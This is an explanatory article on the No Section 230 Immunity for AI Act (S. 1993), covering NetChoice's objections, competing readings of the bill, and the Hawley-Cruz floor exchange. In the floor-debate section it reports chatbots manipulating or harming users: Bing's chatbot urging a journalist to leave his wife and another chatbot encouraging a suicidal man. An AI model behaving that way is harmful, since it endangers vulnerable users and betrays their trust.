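# NetChoice's opposition to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

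## What Section 230 protects and what the bill would have changed

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) was a United States Senate bill that would have stopped online companies from using Section 230 as a defense in lawsuits over generative AI. Section 230 is the 1996 law under which these companies are generally not liable for what other people post. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 14 June 2023. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called it badly drafted and urged senators to reject it. On 13 December 2023, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote if no senator objects.

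NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the tax category for business leagues, and its *About Us* page describes it as "supported by a coalition of online businesses". Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, sits on its board. Several members build generative AI. Four months before the bill, the *Declaration of Carl Szabo in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), a sworn statement by NetChoice's general counsel, named Amazon, Google and Meta as members. The *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland* (2024) still listed all three. In May 2026, NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Nebraska's attorney general, gave a partial list that included Meta and Google's YouTube. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago’s Social Media Tax* also named Amazon as a member. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear in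 none of these lists. NetChoice therefore spoke for companies that both make generative AI and host large amounts of other people's posts, and the bill touched both businesses.

### How Section 230 works

If a customer posts an online review that falsely calls a restaurant owner a thief, the owner can sue the customer for defamation. If a newspaper printed the same words, the owner could sue the newspaper too, because publishers are legally responsible for what they print. Subsection (c)(1) of Section 230 blocks a similar lawsuit against the online service that hosts the review. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

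A defendant who relies on (c)(1) has to establish three things:

- It provides or uses an interactive computer service. The term covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, which takes in Facebook, Google and Amazon.
- The claim would make it answer as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- The information came from somebody else.

Disputes about AI arise over the third point. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", one piece of content can have two providers. A website that helps develop a user's unlawful post may have no protection for it, even if the user wrote most of it.

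To decide whether Section 230 protects a service, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The leading example is a housing case against Roommates.com. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, did not contribute to discrimination, even when users filled it with discriminatory wishes. The site's search and email systems, which filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, did contribute, so the site had no protection for them. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, another appeals court protected Google over a misleading search snippet because Google had only removed spaces and changed fonts in text that others had written. By contrast,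 the website in *FTC v. Accusearch* had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them, and the court held it responsible for developing the information.

Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects taking material down. A provider or user is not liable for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. This protection applies regardless of who wrote the material. Courts have also applied (c)(1), which does not require a showing of good faith, to some removals.

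Subsection (e) contains the existing exceptions. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. States may enforce their own laws if those are consistent with Section 230, so a state defamation claim can proceed only if (c)(1) allows it. The fifth paragraph, which Congress added in 2018, removes the protection for certain sex-trafficking claims and charges. S. 1993 would have added a sixth paragraph using the sentence pattern of the fifth.

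### What the sponsors wanted

Hawley and Blumenthal led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In May 2023 they had held a hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other witnesses agreed that Congress needed to act on AI. The press release for the bill, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave the example of deepfakes, lifelike false images that can ruin the people they depict, and argued that companies complicit in making them should answer in court. Hawley also said, "Victims deserve their day in court," and presented the bill as a way to avoid repeating with AI what Congress had done with the large technology companies under Section 230. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for business decisions while still developing their products.

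The release is inconsistent about whether AI companies already had immunity. In one place the bill "would clarify" that the immunity does not apply to generative AI, which implies that they had none, and in another it "strips immunity from AI companies", which implies that they did. Axios' *First look*, published the day the bill was introduced, found legal experts divided on the question, so the sponsors could plausibly have meant either.

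The release also promised to "empower" injured Americans to sue AI companies in federal or state court. That oversells the bill, which would have removed one defence but created no new right to sue. A plaintiff would still have needed a claim under another law and the evidence to prove it.

### The two amendments

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) is a single section with two insertions. The first, a new paragraph (e)(6), says that nothing in Section 230 "other than subsection (c)(2)(A)" shall impair or limit certain claims. A site that used AI to remove harassment in good faith would therefore have kept its (c)(2)(A) protection for the removal, but it could no longer have defended the removal under (c)(1). The exception also left out (c)(2)(B), which protects companies that give other people the tools to filter content, so a firm that sold a filter containing generative AI could have lost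 that protection.

The paragraph would have applied to "any claim in a civil action or charge in a criminal prosecution" under federal or state law. Section 230 already doesn't block federal prosecutions, so the change would have affected only state prosecutions and civil suits under federal or state law. These could involve any subject, including defamation, invasion of privacy, consumer fraud and product liability (the law that makes sellers answer for defective products). The sex-trafficking paragraph is much narrower because it names the statutes on which a claim or charge must be based.

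S. 1993 would have removed immunity only for claims "against the provider of an interactive computer service". Subsection (c)(1) also protects users, and the bill would not have changed that. Someone who forwarded another person's AI-generated image could still have invoked Section 230, but the company whose tool made the image could not have.

The paragraph applies if the conduct underlying the claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service". Provision covers a company that offers the public a chatbot or an image generator. Use is broader and includes a service that runs generative AI in its own operations, for instance to summarise reviews or translate posts. The Congressional Research Service read the phrase broadly and concluded that the bill would remove immunity for AI providers and "in any claim involving a provider's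 use of generative AI".

The last words, "by the interactive computer service", would have limited the bill to services that used or provided the AI themselves. In the sponsors' example, a man makes a deepfake of a colleague with one company's image generator and uploads it to an unrelated forum. The company that ran the generator could not have used Section 230 as a defense. The forum would have kept its protection for hosting the picture because it neither used nor provided the AI, although the hosting may harm the colleague most.

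The second insertion defines generative AI as an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system with that capability meets the definition even if it generated nothing in the case at hand. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence" or "novel", and it sets no minimum size or power for the system. Read strictly, the word "and" would require a system to produce every medium in the list, which would exclude text-only chatbots. A court would probably have read it as "or", because the sponsors' release named large language models among the technologies that had prompted the bill.

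### Two readings of "the conduct underlying the claim"

Most of the disagreement about how far the bill reached comes down to these five words and the loose verb "involves" that follows them.

On the narrow reading, a court would first identify the wrong the plaintiff alleges and then ask whether the service's generative AI played a part in it. A service would lose its protection in a suit over a false sentence its AI wrote, but would keep it if a human wrote the sentence and the AI was doing something else on the same website.

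On the broad reading, the bill would apply whenever a service has generative AI in it. Hosting a post requires running a website's software, and if some of that software is generative AI, then the hosting "involves" its use. The think tank TechFreedom, which organised a coalition letter against the bill, headed its statement *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk*. The claim that *all* user content is at risk depends on the broad reading, or something close to it.

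The narrow reading fits the text better. If the mere presence of AI were enough, the drafters could have removed the protection from any service that uses or provides it, without needing to mention the conduct underlying the claim. The sex-trafficking paragraph contains the same phrase, and in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) the Ninth Circuit took it to mean the website's own conduct, not its users'. Judges used to that approach would have looked at what the service itself had done with the AI.

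That precedent is limited, however, because the sex-trafficking paragraph requires the underlying conduct to *constitute* a violation of a named statute, while S. 1993 required it only to *involve* AI, a far weaker link. Even the narrow reading gives no clear answer in some cases. Suppose a site's AI moderator examines a libellous post and lets it through, or its AI translates the post faithfully for readers abroad. A human wrote the libel in both cases, but the plaintiff is complaining that the site published it, and the AI played a part in the publishing. The sponsors did not include a sentence requiring that the AI generate the unlawful content itself, which would have settled most such cases.

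### A chatbot's false accusation and a user's libel

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a schoolteacher, and it falsely answers that the teacher was convicted of fraud. No source reports such a conviction. The teacher files a defamation suit against the company that runs the chatbot.

The outcome under existing law is contested. The company runs an interactive computer service, and defamation is the standard example of a claim that treats the defendant as a publisher. The outcome therefore depends on whether the accusation is information from "another" provider. The teacher would argue that it is not, because nobody else wrote it. The company could reply that its system generates text only from a user's prompt and other people's writing. By December 2023, two plaintiffs had brought somewhat similar suits. A radio host had sued OpenAI, and a man had sued Microsoft after Bing confused him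 with a convicted namesake. The Congressional Research Service noted that month that neither company had raised Section 230 and that no court had yet decided whether it protects providers of generative AI products.

Under S. 1993, the teacher would not have had to win that argument. The company's generative AI produced the false statement at issue, so the company would have lost its protection under both the narrow and the broad reading. The teacher would still have had to prove defamation, including that the company was at fault. If courts would have denied AI companies the defence anyway, the bill would only have saved both sides in this case the cost of arguing about it.

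Suppose a user falsely writes on a neighbourhood forum that the man next door is a burglar. The forum offers predictive text, which suggests the next word as people type, but the user ignores the suggestions and types every word. The neighbour sues the forum.

Existing law protects the forum because the user is the information content provider, and a text box with optional suggestions looks much like the open box in the Roommates.com case. The neighbour can still sue the user.

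Under the bill, a court would first have had to decide whether predictive text is generative AI. NetChoice warned in June 2023 that the bill would endanger autocorrect, and the definition leaves room for that worry. A predictive keyboard produces text from data that a person provides, and a large language model also works by predicting the next word. It is unclear whether a one-word suggestion counts as "novel" text. If it does not, the forum would keep its protection. If it does, the narrow reading would still protect the forum, because the suggestions played no part in the libel, but the broad reading would not, because the forum provided generative AI in the box where the user wrote the post.

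The case is harder if the user types "the man next door is a", the forum's software suggests "burglar", and the user accepts. Because the defamatory word came from the forum's own system, the bill would probably have removed the protection even on the narrow reading. Existing law is less clear. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines against defamation claims over automatic search suggestions, reasoning that the suggestions only reflected what other websites and users had already connected with the plaintiff's name. A forum could make that argument if its software had picked up the word from users' earlier posts about the same man. The argument would be harder to make if the software had suggested "burglar" only because it was a likely way to end the sentence.

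## NetChoice's objections and the failed attempt to pass the bill

NetChoice issued two statements about S. 1993, in June and December 2023, and Carl Szabo, its vice president and general counsel, spoke for it in both. The first, *Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*, appeared when the senators introduced the bill. Szabo warned that the bill "would jeopardize important tools like autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines". He also complained that it did not define generative AI properly and argued that state and federal rules already covered AI products.

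In the headline of its December statement, NetChoice told Congress, "Don't Stifle AI With Lazy Legislation". It published the statement on a day when it expected the sponsors to bring the bill to the Senate floor. NetChoice objected that the bill had never had a hearing and that the drafters had not checked their definitions. Szabo said that this bill and others like it "risk bringing American innovation and investment to a screeching halt". He asked senators to "insist on regular order", the usual path through hearings, committee amendment and floor debate.

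### Autocorrect, recommendations and search engines

Autocorrect might have met the bill's definition of generative AI. An old-fashioned spellchecker replaces a word with the nearest match from a list, which is hard to call novel text. A grammar tool that runs on a large language model can rewrite whole sentences and would plainly qualify. An article in Above the Law, reprinted from the technology blog Techdirt, said that autocomplete "probably" met the definition and that spelling and grammar checkers "arguably" did. A plaintiff would also have had to connect the tool to the harm. If a user wrote that a local doctor "was never suspended" and the website's grammar tool dropped the word "never", the tool would have created the libel, and it is hard to see why the website should escape a lawsuit. If the tool only moved a comma in a sentence that was already libellous, the narrow reading of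 the bill would have left the website protected.

In the same article's example, someone posts a libel on Facebook next to an unrelated AI-generated image, and Facebook's owner, Meta, loses its protection. That overstates the bill, which did not apply to images from another company's generator. If the image came from Meta's own generator, Meta would have lost its protection only on the broad reading of the bill.

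Szabo's warning about recommendations is better founded, although NetChoice did not explain why. An ordinary recommendation system ranks posts that people have written. It generates no new text or pictures, so it falls outside the definition. But the definition requires only the capability to generate, so a service that ranks posts with a large language model would be using generative AI even if users never saw any text from the model. Someone who sues over a recommendation is also complaining about the service's own decision to promote the post, so the AI would have played a part in the conduct underlying the claim. The service could then have lost its protection even on the narrow reading, even though a human wrote the whole post.

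A similar distinction applies to search engines. A search engine provides generative AI if it writes its own answer at the top of the page, but not if it only returns links and copied snippets, since that generates nothing new. The sponsors meant the bill to cover search engines that write answers. When Hawley later argued for it in the Senate, one of his examples was the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

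S. 1993 would not have made any of these tools unlawful. It set no standards for AI products and gave no agency power over them, although NetChoice said the bill "broadly regulates" AI.

NetChoice also argued that the definition was vague enough to cover any action a computer takes, and even calculators, according to *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote* (Cohen, 2023), a report for the Daily Caller News Foundation. This is wrong, because a calculator is not an artificial intelligence system in any ordinary sense of the words, and the sums it produces are not novel media.

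### The definition of generative AI

In June, NetChoice called the bill's definition of generative AI circular and quoted it as "an artificial intelligence system that generates [media]". The bill defines it as a system "capable of generating novel" media "based on prompts or other forms of data provided by a person", and does not contain the phrase NetChoice quoted.

NetChoice left out "novel" and the reference to prompts, which both narrow the definition, and this makes the definition look less specific than it is. NetChoice also weakened its case by leaving out "capable of," which widens the definition and is the best evidence for its complaint that the bill reached too far.

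The charge of circularity is half right. A definition is circular if readers must already know what a term means before they can apply it. The bill explains that a "generative" system must be able to make new text, pictures, sound or other media from what a person gives it. But it doesn't explain "artificial intelligence", which appears in both the term and its definition. In December Szabo focused on this omission, complaining that the bill "doesn't even correctly define 'artificial intelligence'".

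A court would have had to use the ordinary meaning, which settles the question for ChatGPT and for a calculator but gives little help with a spellchecker or a predictive keyboard. Companies could not have known in advance whether such tools put them at risk. This is a good reason to send the bill through committee, where one added sentence could have fixed most of the problem. But it is a poor reason to call the bill "not ready for serious discussion", as NetChoice did in both statements, because NetChoice was also asking for discussion.

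### Laws that already cover AI

Szabo's examples of existing law all concerned discrimination. He argued that a firm that discriminates in hiring, lending, mortgage applications or education is liable whether it used AI or any other tool.

That is true but incomplete. A bank that lets software reject a mortgage application has made its own decision and is responsible for it. Section 230 seldom applies in such a case, because the applicant isn't suing the bank for publishing somebody else's words, so S. 1993 would have changed little. The bill mattered for harms that come from what a system writes or shows people, such as a false accusation, a deepfake, or a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm, and NetChoice's examples include none of these.

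NetChoice could also have cited defamation and product liability law, which do address those harms. But these laws help a victim only if Section 230 does not block the lawsuit, and whether it does so for AI output was the unsettled question behind the bill. The article in Above the Law addressed this question, arguing that the bill was unnecessary if Section 230 does not protect AI output. NetChoice did not take a position on it in either statement, so its argument from existing law is incomplete.

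### The missing hearing and the threat to investment

NetChoice was right that the bill never had a hearing. The official bill history at GovInfo (2023) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, both on 14 June 2023. The committee never met to amend the bill either.

The sponsors had discussed the subject in public, though in a different committee. Axios (2023) reported that Section 230 "came up a lot" at their Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 16 May, four weeks before the bill was introduced. The subcommittee held another AI hearing on 12 September. Neither hearing could replace one in the committee responsible for the bill, where members could have questioned witnesses on its wording and then amended it.

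Szabo gave no evidence for his prediction that investment would come to a screeching halt. James Erwin went further in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security*, an article for the website Digital Liberty, arguing that the bill would "obliterate" American AI development, drive the industry to China or the United Arab Emirates, and so make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. He started from the mistaken claim that companies would be liable for anything people did with their tools, when in fact the bill created no new right to sue.

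The investment figures from that year are also hard to reconcile with the prediction. Senator Cruz told the Senate in December that American AI startups had attracted more than $38 billion in 2023. No court had yet decided that Section 230 protected the makers of chatbots, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in May that he thought people could sue his company under current law. Investors were evidently willing to fund these companies without a guarantee of immunity. The prediction is more plausible for websites that host users' posts and have added AI features, because the broad reading would have taken away their well-established defence.

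### The hotline and the date of NetChoice's second statement

A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so sponsors try to find out beforehand whether anyone will object. They use a hotline, a notice sent to all Senate offices so that any senator who opposes passing the bill this way can respond. If nobody objects, the bill can pass in an almost empty chamber.

For about a week, opponents of S. 1993 kept expecting an attempt to pass it. On 7 December, Erwin expected one that day and thought members of the Commerce Committee would block it. Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* relayed reports of an attempt at 5:30 p.m., apparently on Tuesday 12 December, the day after a coalition of advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders against the bill. On 14 December, Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* described rumours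 of two hotlines in the previous week and another attempt on the Tuesday night. These rumours do not establish that anyone sent a hotline notice.

NetChoice's December statement is undated. NetChoice wrote that the sponsors were expected to bring the bill to the Senate "today", which would have been reasonable to write on 7, 12 or 13 December. The statement dates from the ten days or so before the bill was blocked, but nothing in its wording ties it to the 13th.

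### Hawley's case on the Senate floor

On Wednesday 13 December, Hawley asked for consent to take S. 1993 away from the Commerce Committee, bring it straight to the floor and treat it as passed, with no chance for senators to amend it. The House would still have had to pass the bill before it could become law. The exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) because the Senate was debating the annual defence bill at the time.

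Most of Hawley's examples concerned chatbots and vulnerable people. Bing's chatbot had told a journalist that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Another chatbot had asked a user who wanted to die why he had not done it sooner, and the man had killed himself. Hawley added that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year, almost 30 percent for help with anxiety or mental health. He argued that parents could do nothing about such harms in court because Section 230 gave technology companies an immunity that no other industry had.

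Hawley compared this with baby powder. He said Johnson & Johnson put asbestos in its powder and stopped after people sued. He wanted parents to have the same power over AI companies.

The comparison works for part of the bill. Johnson & Johnson sold its own powder, and a company whose chatbot encourages a suicide is in a similar position if the chatbot's words are the company's own product. The parents would still have to prove that the words caused the death. A forum that hosts a stranger's post is more like a shop with a noticeboard. The broad reading of the bill would have exposed the forum to liability too if it had an AI feature, and the baby powder comparison doesn't justify that. Techdirt rejected the comparison altogether, arguing that poisoning children is different from exposing them to speech.

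Hawley also told the Senate that earlier that year he had asked all the company witnesses who testified before the Judiciary Committee whether Section 230 covered them when it came to AI. "They all said no," he said.

Contemporary accounts support a weaker version of this claim. After the May hearing, Axios wrote that there seemed to be consensus that Section 230 *should* not apply to AI, which is a view about policy rather than about what the law already meant. It reported that Hawley asked Altman a different question, whether OpenAI should be liable for harming people. Altman answered that he thought some current laws allowed such suits and that clearer laws would be good. Axios inferred that he "may believe" Section 230 did not apply. The June press release from Hawley's office said of the three May witnesses only that they agreed Congress needed to act. Hawley may also have had the September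 hearing in mind; the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among its witnesses. Altman's answer fits Hawley's general point, but it does not show that every witness gave a flat "no."

It was also odd to say that Section 230 kept parents out of court if the companies accepted that it did not cover their AI. Hawley proposed to "put that to the test" by passing the bill, so that no company could change its position once somebody sued.

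### Cruz's objection

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the ranking member of the Commerce Committee, its most senior minority-party member. He agreed with Hawley that large technology companies were harming children and censoring speech, but objected on two grounds.

One objection was procedural, since the Commerce Committee had not considered or amended the bill and nobody had testified about its effects. Cruz pointed out that the committee had sent 22 other bills to the Senate. He contrasted S. 1993 with the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, which he had co-sponsored. That bill had 70 Senate co-sponsors and a full committee debate, and only two senators voted against it.

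Cruz also objected to the substance of the bill. He feared that it would slow American companies in a race with China, whose AI companies had attracted less than a fourteenth as much investment as American ones. He agreed that "section 230 is too broad", but doubted that removing large parts of it would achieve what he and Hawley wanted. He thought that repealing it outright would lead to more censorship, and preferred to take immunity away from companies that censored lawful speech, to discourage them from doing so.

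Hawley asked why Cruz would not let people go to court, which he recalled Cruz recommending at a Judiciary hearing. Cruz replied that he was open to using liability against technology companies, but "in a focused and targeted way". He did not think it prudent to let trial lawyers sue every technology company over AI. Hawley answered that the target should be equal treatment, with AI companies facing the same lawsuits as everybody else, and that parents who sued might win or lose.

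Neither senator discussed the bill's text. They could have narrowed it to content the AI itself had generated, or listed the kinds of claim it would allow, as the sex-trafficking exception does. Either change would have brought the bill closer to the targeted one Cruz said he could support, while still covering Hawley's chatbot cases. A committee could have worked this out quickly, but a unanimous consent request provided no opportunity to do so.

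Cruz and NetChoice agreed that the bill needed committee consideration and endangered American innovation, though Cruz did not mention autocorrect or circular definitions. They differed on Section 230. NetChoice did not suggest in either statement that the law needed narrowing, and its members would have had little to gain from Cruz's plan to penalise them for removing posts.

There is no evidence that NetChoice persuaded Cruz to object. In June NetChoice quoted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, but there is no record of Cruz borrowing from NetChoice. Cruz also had his own reason to object, because Hawley was asking the Senate to bypass the committee on which Cruz led the Republicans. In the week before the floor request, Techdirt had heard that either Cruz or Senator Rand Paul might object, and that no Democrat was interested in doing so.

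### What happened to the bill

After Cruz objected, the presiding officer announced, "The objection is heard", and the request failed. Hawley had asked to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and there was no roll call. Some reports nevertheless described a defeat by the whole Senate. Cohen wrote that the Senate "shot down" the bill, under a headline about a "Landmark Vote", although his article explained that any objection would defeat the request. Tech Policy Press's tracker entry, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), described a motion "to force a vote" that the Senate had rejected. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), and the Washington Examiner, in *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023), both used the accurate word, "blocked".

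Only Cruz objected, and the other senators did not have to take a side, so the failed attempt does not show whether a majority supported the bill.

S. 1993 stayed with the Commerce Committee, which took no further action on it. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

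## The argument that the bill would bring costly lawsuits

A coalition organised by TechFreedom argued that S. 1993 would bring costly lawsuits. In a letter to Senate leaders on 11 December 2023, *S. 1993, "No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act"* (2023), the coalition wrote that online services would have to give up generative AI or face "crushing liability". In its two statements on the bill, NetChoice warned of lost innovation and investment but did not mention litigation. It does not appear to have made the argument in any other publication.

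The signatories came from different political camps. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. One version of the letter lists ten organisations, TechFreedom named thirteen in its press release, and the longest version lists fourteen, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. NetChoice is not on any of these lists.

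NetChoice has sought early dismissal under Section 230 in other disputes. In one case, which did not concern AI, NetChoice and the trade group Chamber of Progress asked the Ninth Circuit to allow the dismissal of all claims against Google, Meta and Apple by people who had lost money on casino-style games.

### How a weak claim could end in a settlement

A defendant's first chance to end a lawsuit is a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win on them. Section 230 is useful at this stage because the complaint itself often shows that a user wrote the offending words. If the motion fails, the case moves to discovery, and both sides start paying lawyers to search records and question witnesses.

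The coalition argued that S. 1993 would let plaintiffs past the first stage of a lawsuit "simply by plausibly alleging that GenAI was somehow involved with the content". Suppose a dentist sues a small review site over a customer's false review. Under existing law, the site would probably win its motion to dismiss. Under S. 1993, the dentist could allege that the site's AI writing assistant helped draft the review. The site might deny it, but a judge cannot settle a factual dispute on a motion to dismiss, so the case would go to discovery. If the site expected to spend $150,000 on lawyers and could not recover the money even if it won, settling for $40,000 would be cheaper.

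The site might not know whether the allegation was true. The coalition pointed out that users can save text from an AI tool and post it later, and that the site has no reliable way to recognise it. In a separate statement on 12 December, CCIA (2023) warned that the mere possibility that someone had used generative AI could expose services to "costly, potentially meritless lawsuits".

The dentist could get to discovery more easily if courts adopted the broad reading of the bill. The dentist would then only have to point out that the site has an AI feature, which the site probably advertises. Under the narrow reading, the dentist would need facts suggesting that the AI had played a part in this particular review.

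Two fraud cases against Meta show the difference such an allegation can make, even under existing law. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs say that Meta's generative advertising tool helped scammers make their adverts. That case is going to discovery, according to the law firm Finnegan. In March 2026 a California federal judge dismissed another suit over scam adverts because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the adverts (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). The coalition was therefore right that an allegation about AI can lead to discovery. But plaintiffs can already reach discovery when they plausibly allege that a company's AI helped make the unlawful content, so on the narrow reading S. 1993 would have changed less than the coalition feared.

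### State laws, moderation and malicious users

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, and the coalition also feared that S. 1993 would weaken this protection and let states punish speech they disliked. It cited a March 2023 Texas bill that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs. The bill would also have made online services liable for letting Texans see material that helped them get an abortion. The coalition argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced such a law against any service that offered AI tools or used AI for moderation.

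This again depends on the broad reading if a human wrote the post and the site merely has an AI feature. The service could also have challenged the Texas law under the First Amendment, but it would have had to pay for that challenge. Section 230 offers a simpler defence that does not require a court to strike down the law.

The argument about content moderation is stronger because it holds even on the narrow reading. If a service's AI removes a post and the post's author sues, the lawsuit is about something the AI did. Courts dismiss most lawsuits over moderation under (c)(1), but the bill would have left the service only the good-faith defence in (c)(2)(A). Good faith usually depends on facts, so a judge could seldom decide it on a motion to dismiss. The coalition also doubted that anyone could establish that an AI acted in good faith. A court would more likely have asked whether the people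 who chose the system and wrote its instructions did, but that also takes discovery.

OpenAI had used its GPT-4 model to improve its moderation policies. Staff gave the model a policy and some sample posts, examined how it labelled them, and clarified the policy until they were satisfied with the results. The coalition thought that using AI to write a policy in this way might be enough to remove the (c)(1) defence in later lawsuits over decisions made under that policy. The bill's verb "involves" is loose enough to allow that interpretation.

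The coalition's last complaint was that S. 1993 would have kept Section 230's protection for users but removed it from providers. The coalition argued that a malicious user could manipulate ChatGPT into producing a libel and repost it with immunity, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. CCIA also said that the bill "could immunize bad actors". Both overlooked that a user who manipulates a chatbot into writing a libel is probably responsible for it "in part", and so would not be protected. The complaint is fairer about someone who finds the libel online and knowingly spreads it, but Section 230 already protects that person.

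### The defences that would have remained

The coalition treated losing a defence as equivalent to losing a lawsuit when it wrote that the bill would make websites "liable for virtually all content posted to them". A judge can still dismiss a complaint that does not state a valid legal claim, even if the website has no Section 230 defence.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), for example, relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their services. Cistulli explains in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that the Supreme Court required clear evidence that the companies had aided specific acts of terrorism. The complaint did not meet that standard, so the companies won before discovery and the Court did not have to apply Section 230. But they had to go to the Supreme Court to win, which few small firms could afford.

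The First Amendment also protects opinions and makes it hard for public figures to win defamation suits. It has become more useful to defendants in suits over moderation since 2023. NetChoice (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, that the Supreme Court treated ranking and filtering as protected editorial activity in its 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Laws in California and some other states also let defendants ask for early dismissal of SLAPPs, which are lawsuits meant to silence critics.

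These defences are less dependable than Section 230. If the dentist had written to the review site before suing and the site had left the review up, Section 230 would still protect the site. Without Section 230, the dentist could plausibly allege that the site knew the review was false, and the case could go to discovery on what its staff knew.

### What lawsuits cost small firms

The most widely used cost figures come from the *Primer*, a 2019 survey of lawyers by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The lawyers estimated that a motion to dismiss costs $15,000 to $80,000, and that defending a case through discovery costs $100,000 to more than $500,000. The discovery figures are rough, because most of the lawyers could offer only "general guesses" and few had taken such a case to trial.

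Engine's *Startup Perspective Critical in 230 Review* compares the $80,000 with the roughly $78,000 in outside funding that an average startup has at launch, and concludes that a single lawsuit could bankrupt one. The comparison uses the top of the range. It is also a poor guide to the effect of S. 1993, because $80,000 is what a startup might pay for an early dismissal with Section 230's protection. The bill would have added the cost of discovery in cases that would otherwise have ended sooner.

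Cistulli, then a law student at the University of Chicago, used the same survey to argue that exceptions to Section 230 would hurt AI startups more than large companies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that wider liability would entrench large companies because small ones cannot afford the legal costs. In June 2023, Reason (2023) quoted Jess Miers, who had argued that Section 230 protects ChatGPT, as warning that independent developers were "likely unequipped to deal with an inundation of litigation".

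The same legal costs would probably hurt small firms more than large ones. But the size of the burden is unknown, because these estimates cover the cost of only one lawsuit, and there is no good estimate of how many more lawsuits S. 1993 would have caused. The sponsors could have reduced the burden by exempting small hosts or by requiring plaintiffs to state specific facts about what the AI did.

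### Whether AI companies should face the same courts as everyone else

According to his office, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that AI companies be "liable like any other company", which is also an answer to the argument about costs. A toy maker, for example, has no special immunity to end lawsuits over its toys, and it has to buy insurance or pay lawyers.

Keeping companies out of court also leaves the people they injure to bear the losses. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument about social media to the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) said the platforms "have borne few of the costs of the harms they have facilitated". He also described the view that the protection in Section 230(c)(1) had never been necessary, because courts could have developed the rules case by case from the First Amendment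 and ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

Hawley's argument, like his baby powder comparison, is weaker when applied to hosting users' posts than to a chatbot's own words. A forum may receive thousands of posts a day from strangers, and any post could lead to a lawsuit. Carson accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts posts users made with AI.

### *California v. Meta* and the right to an early exit

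The coalition described early dismissal as "a core function of Section 230". In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) weakened that claim. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect young users. Meta asked the trial court to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230. The judge agreed that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed immediately.

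A defendant normally has to wait until a case is over before appealing, with a narrow exception for rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta tried to use that exception by arguing that Section 230 gives companies immunity from suit, meaning a right not to go through litigation at all. A trial would destroy that right even if Meta later won on appeal. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after the trial.

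Meta's best textual argument relied on subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. Meta said that the first half must mean immunity from suit, because otherwise it would add nothing to the second. The judges thought that Congress had probably repeated itself to be safe. They contrasted Section 230 with an antitrust law that expressly grants "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Tenth Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016, seven years before the coalition's letter.

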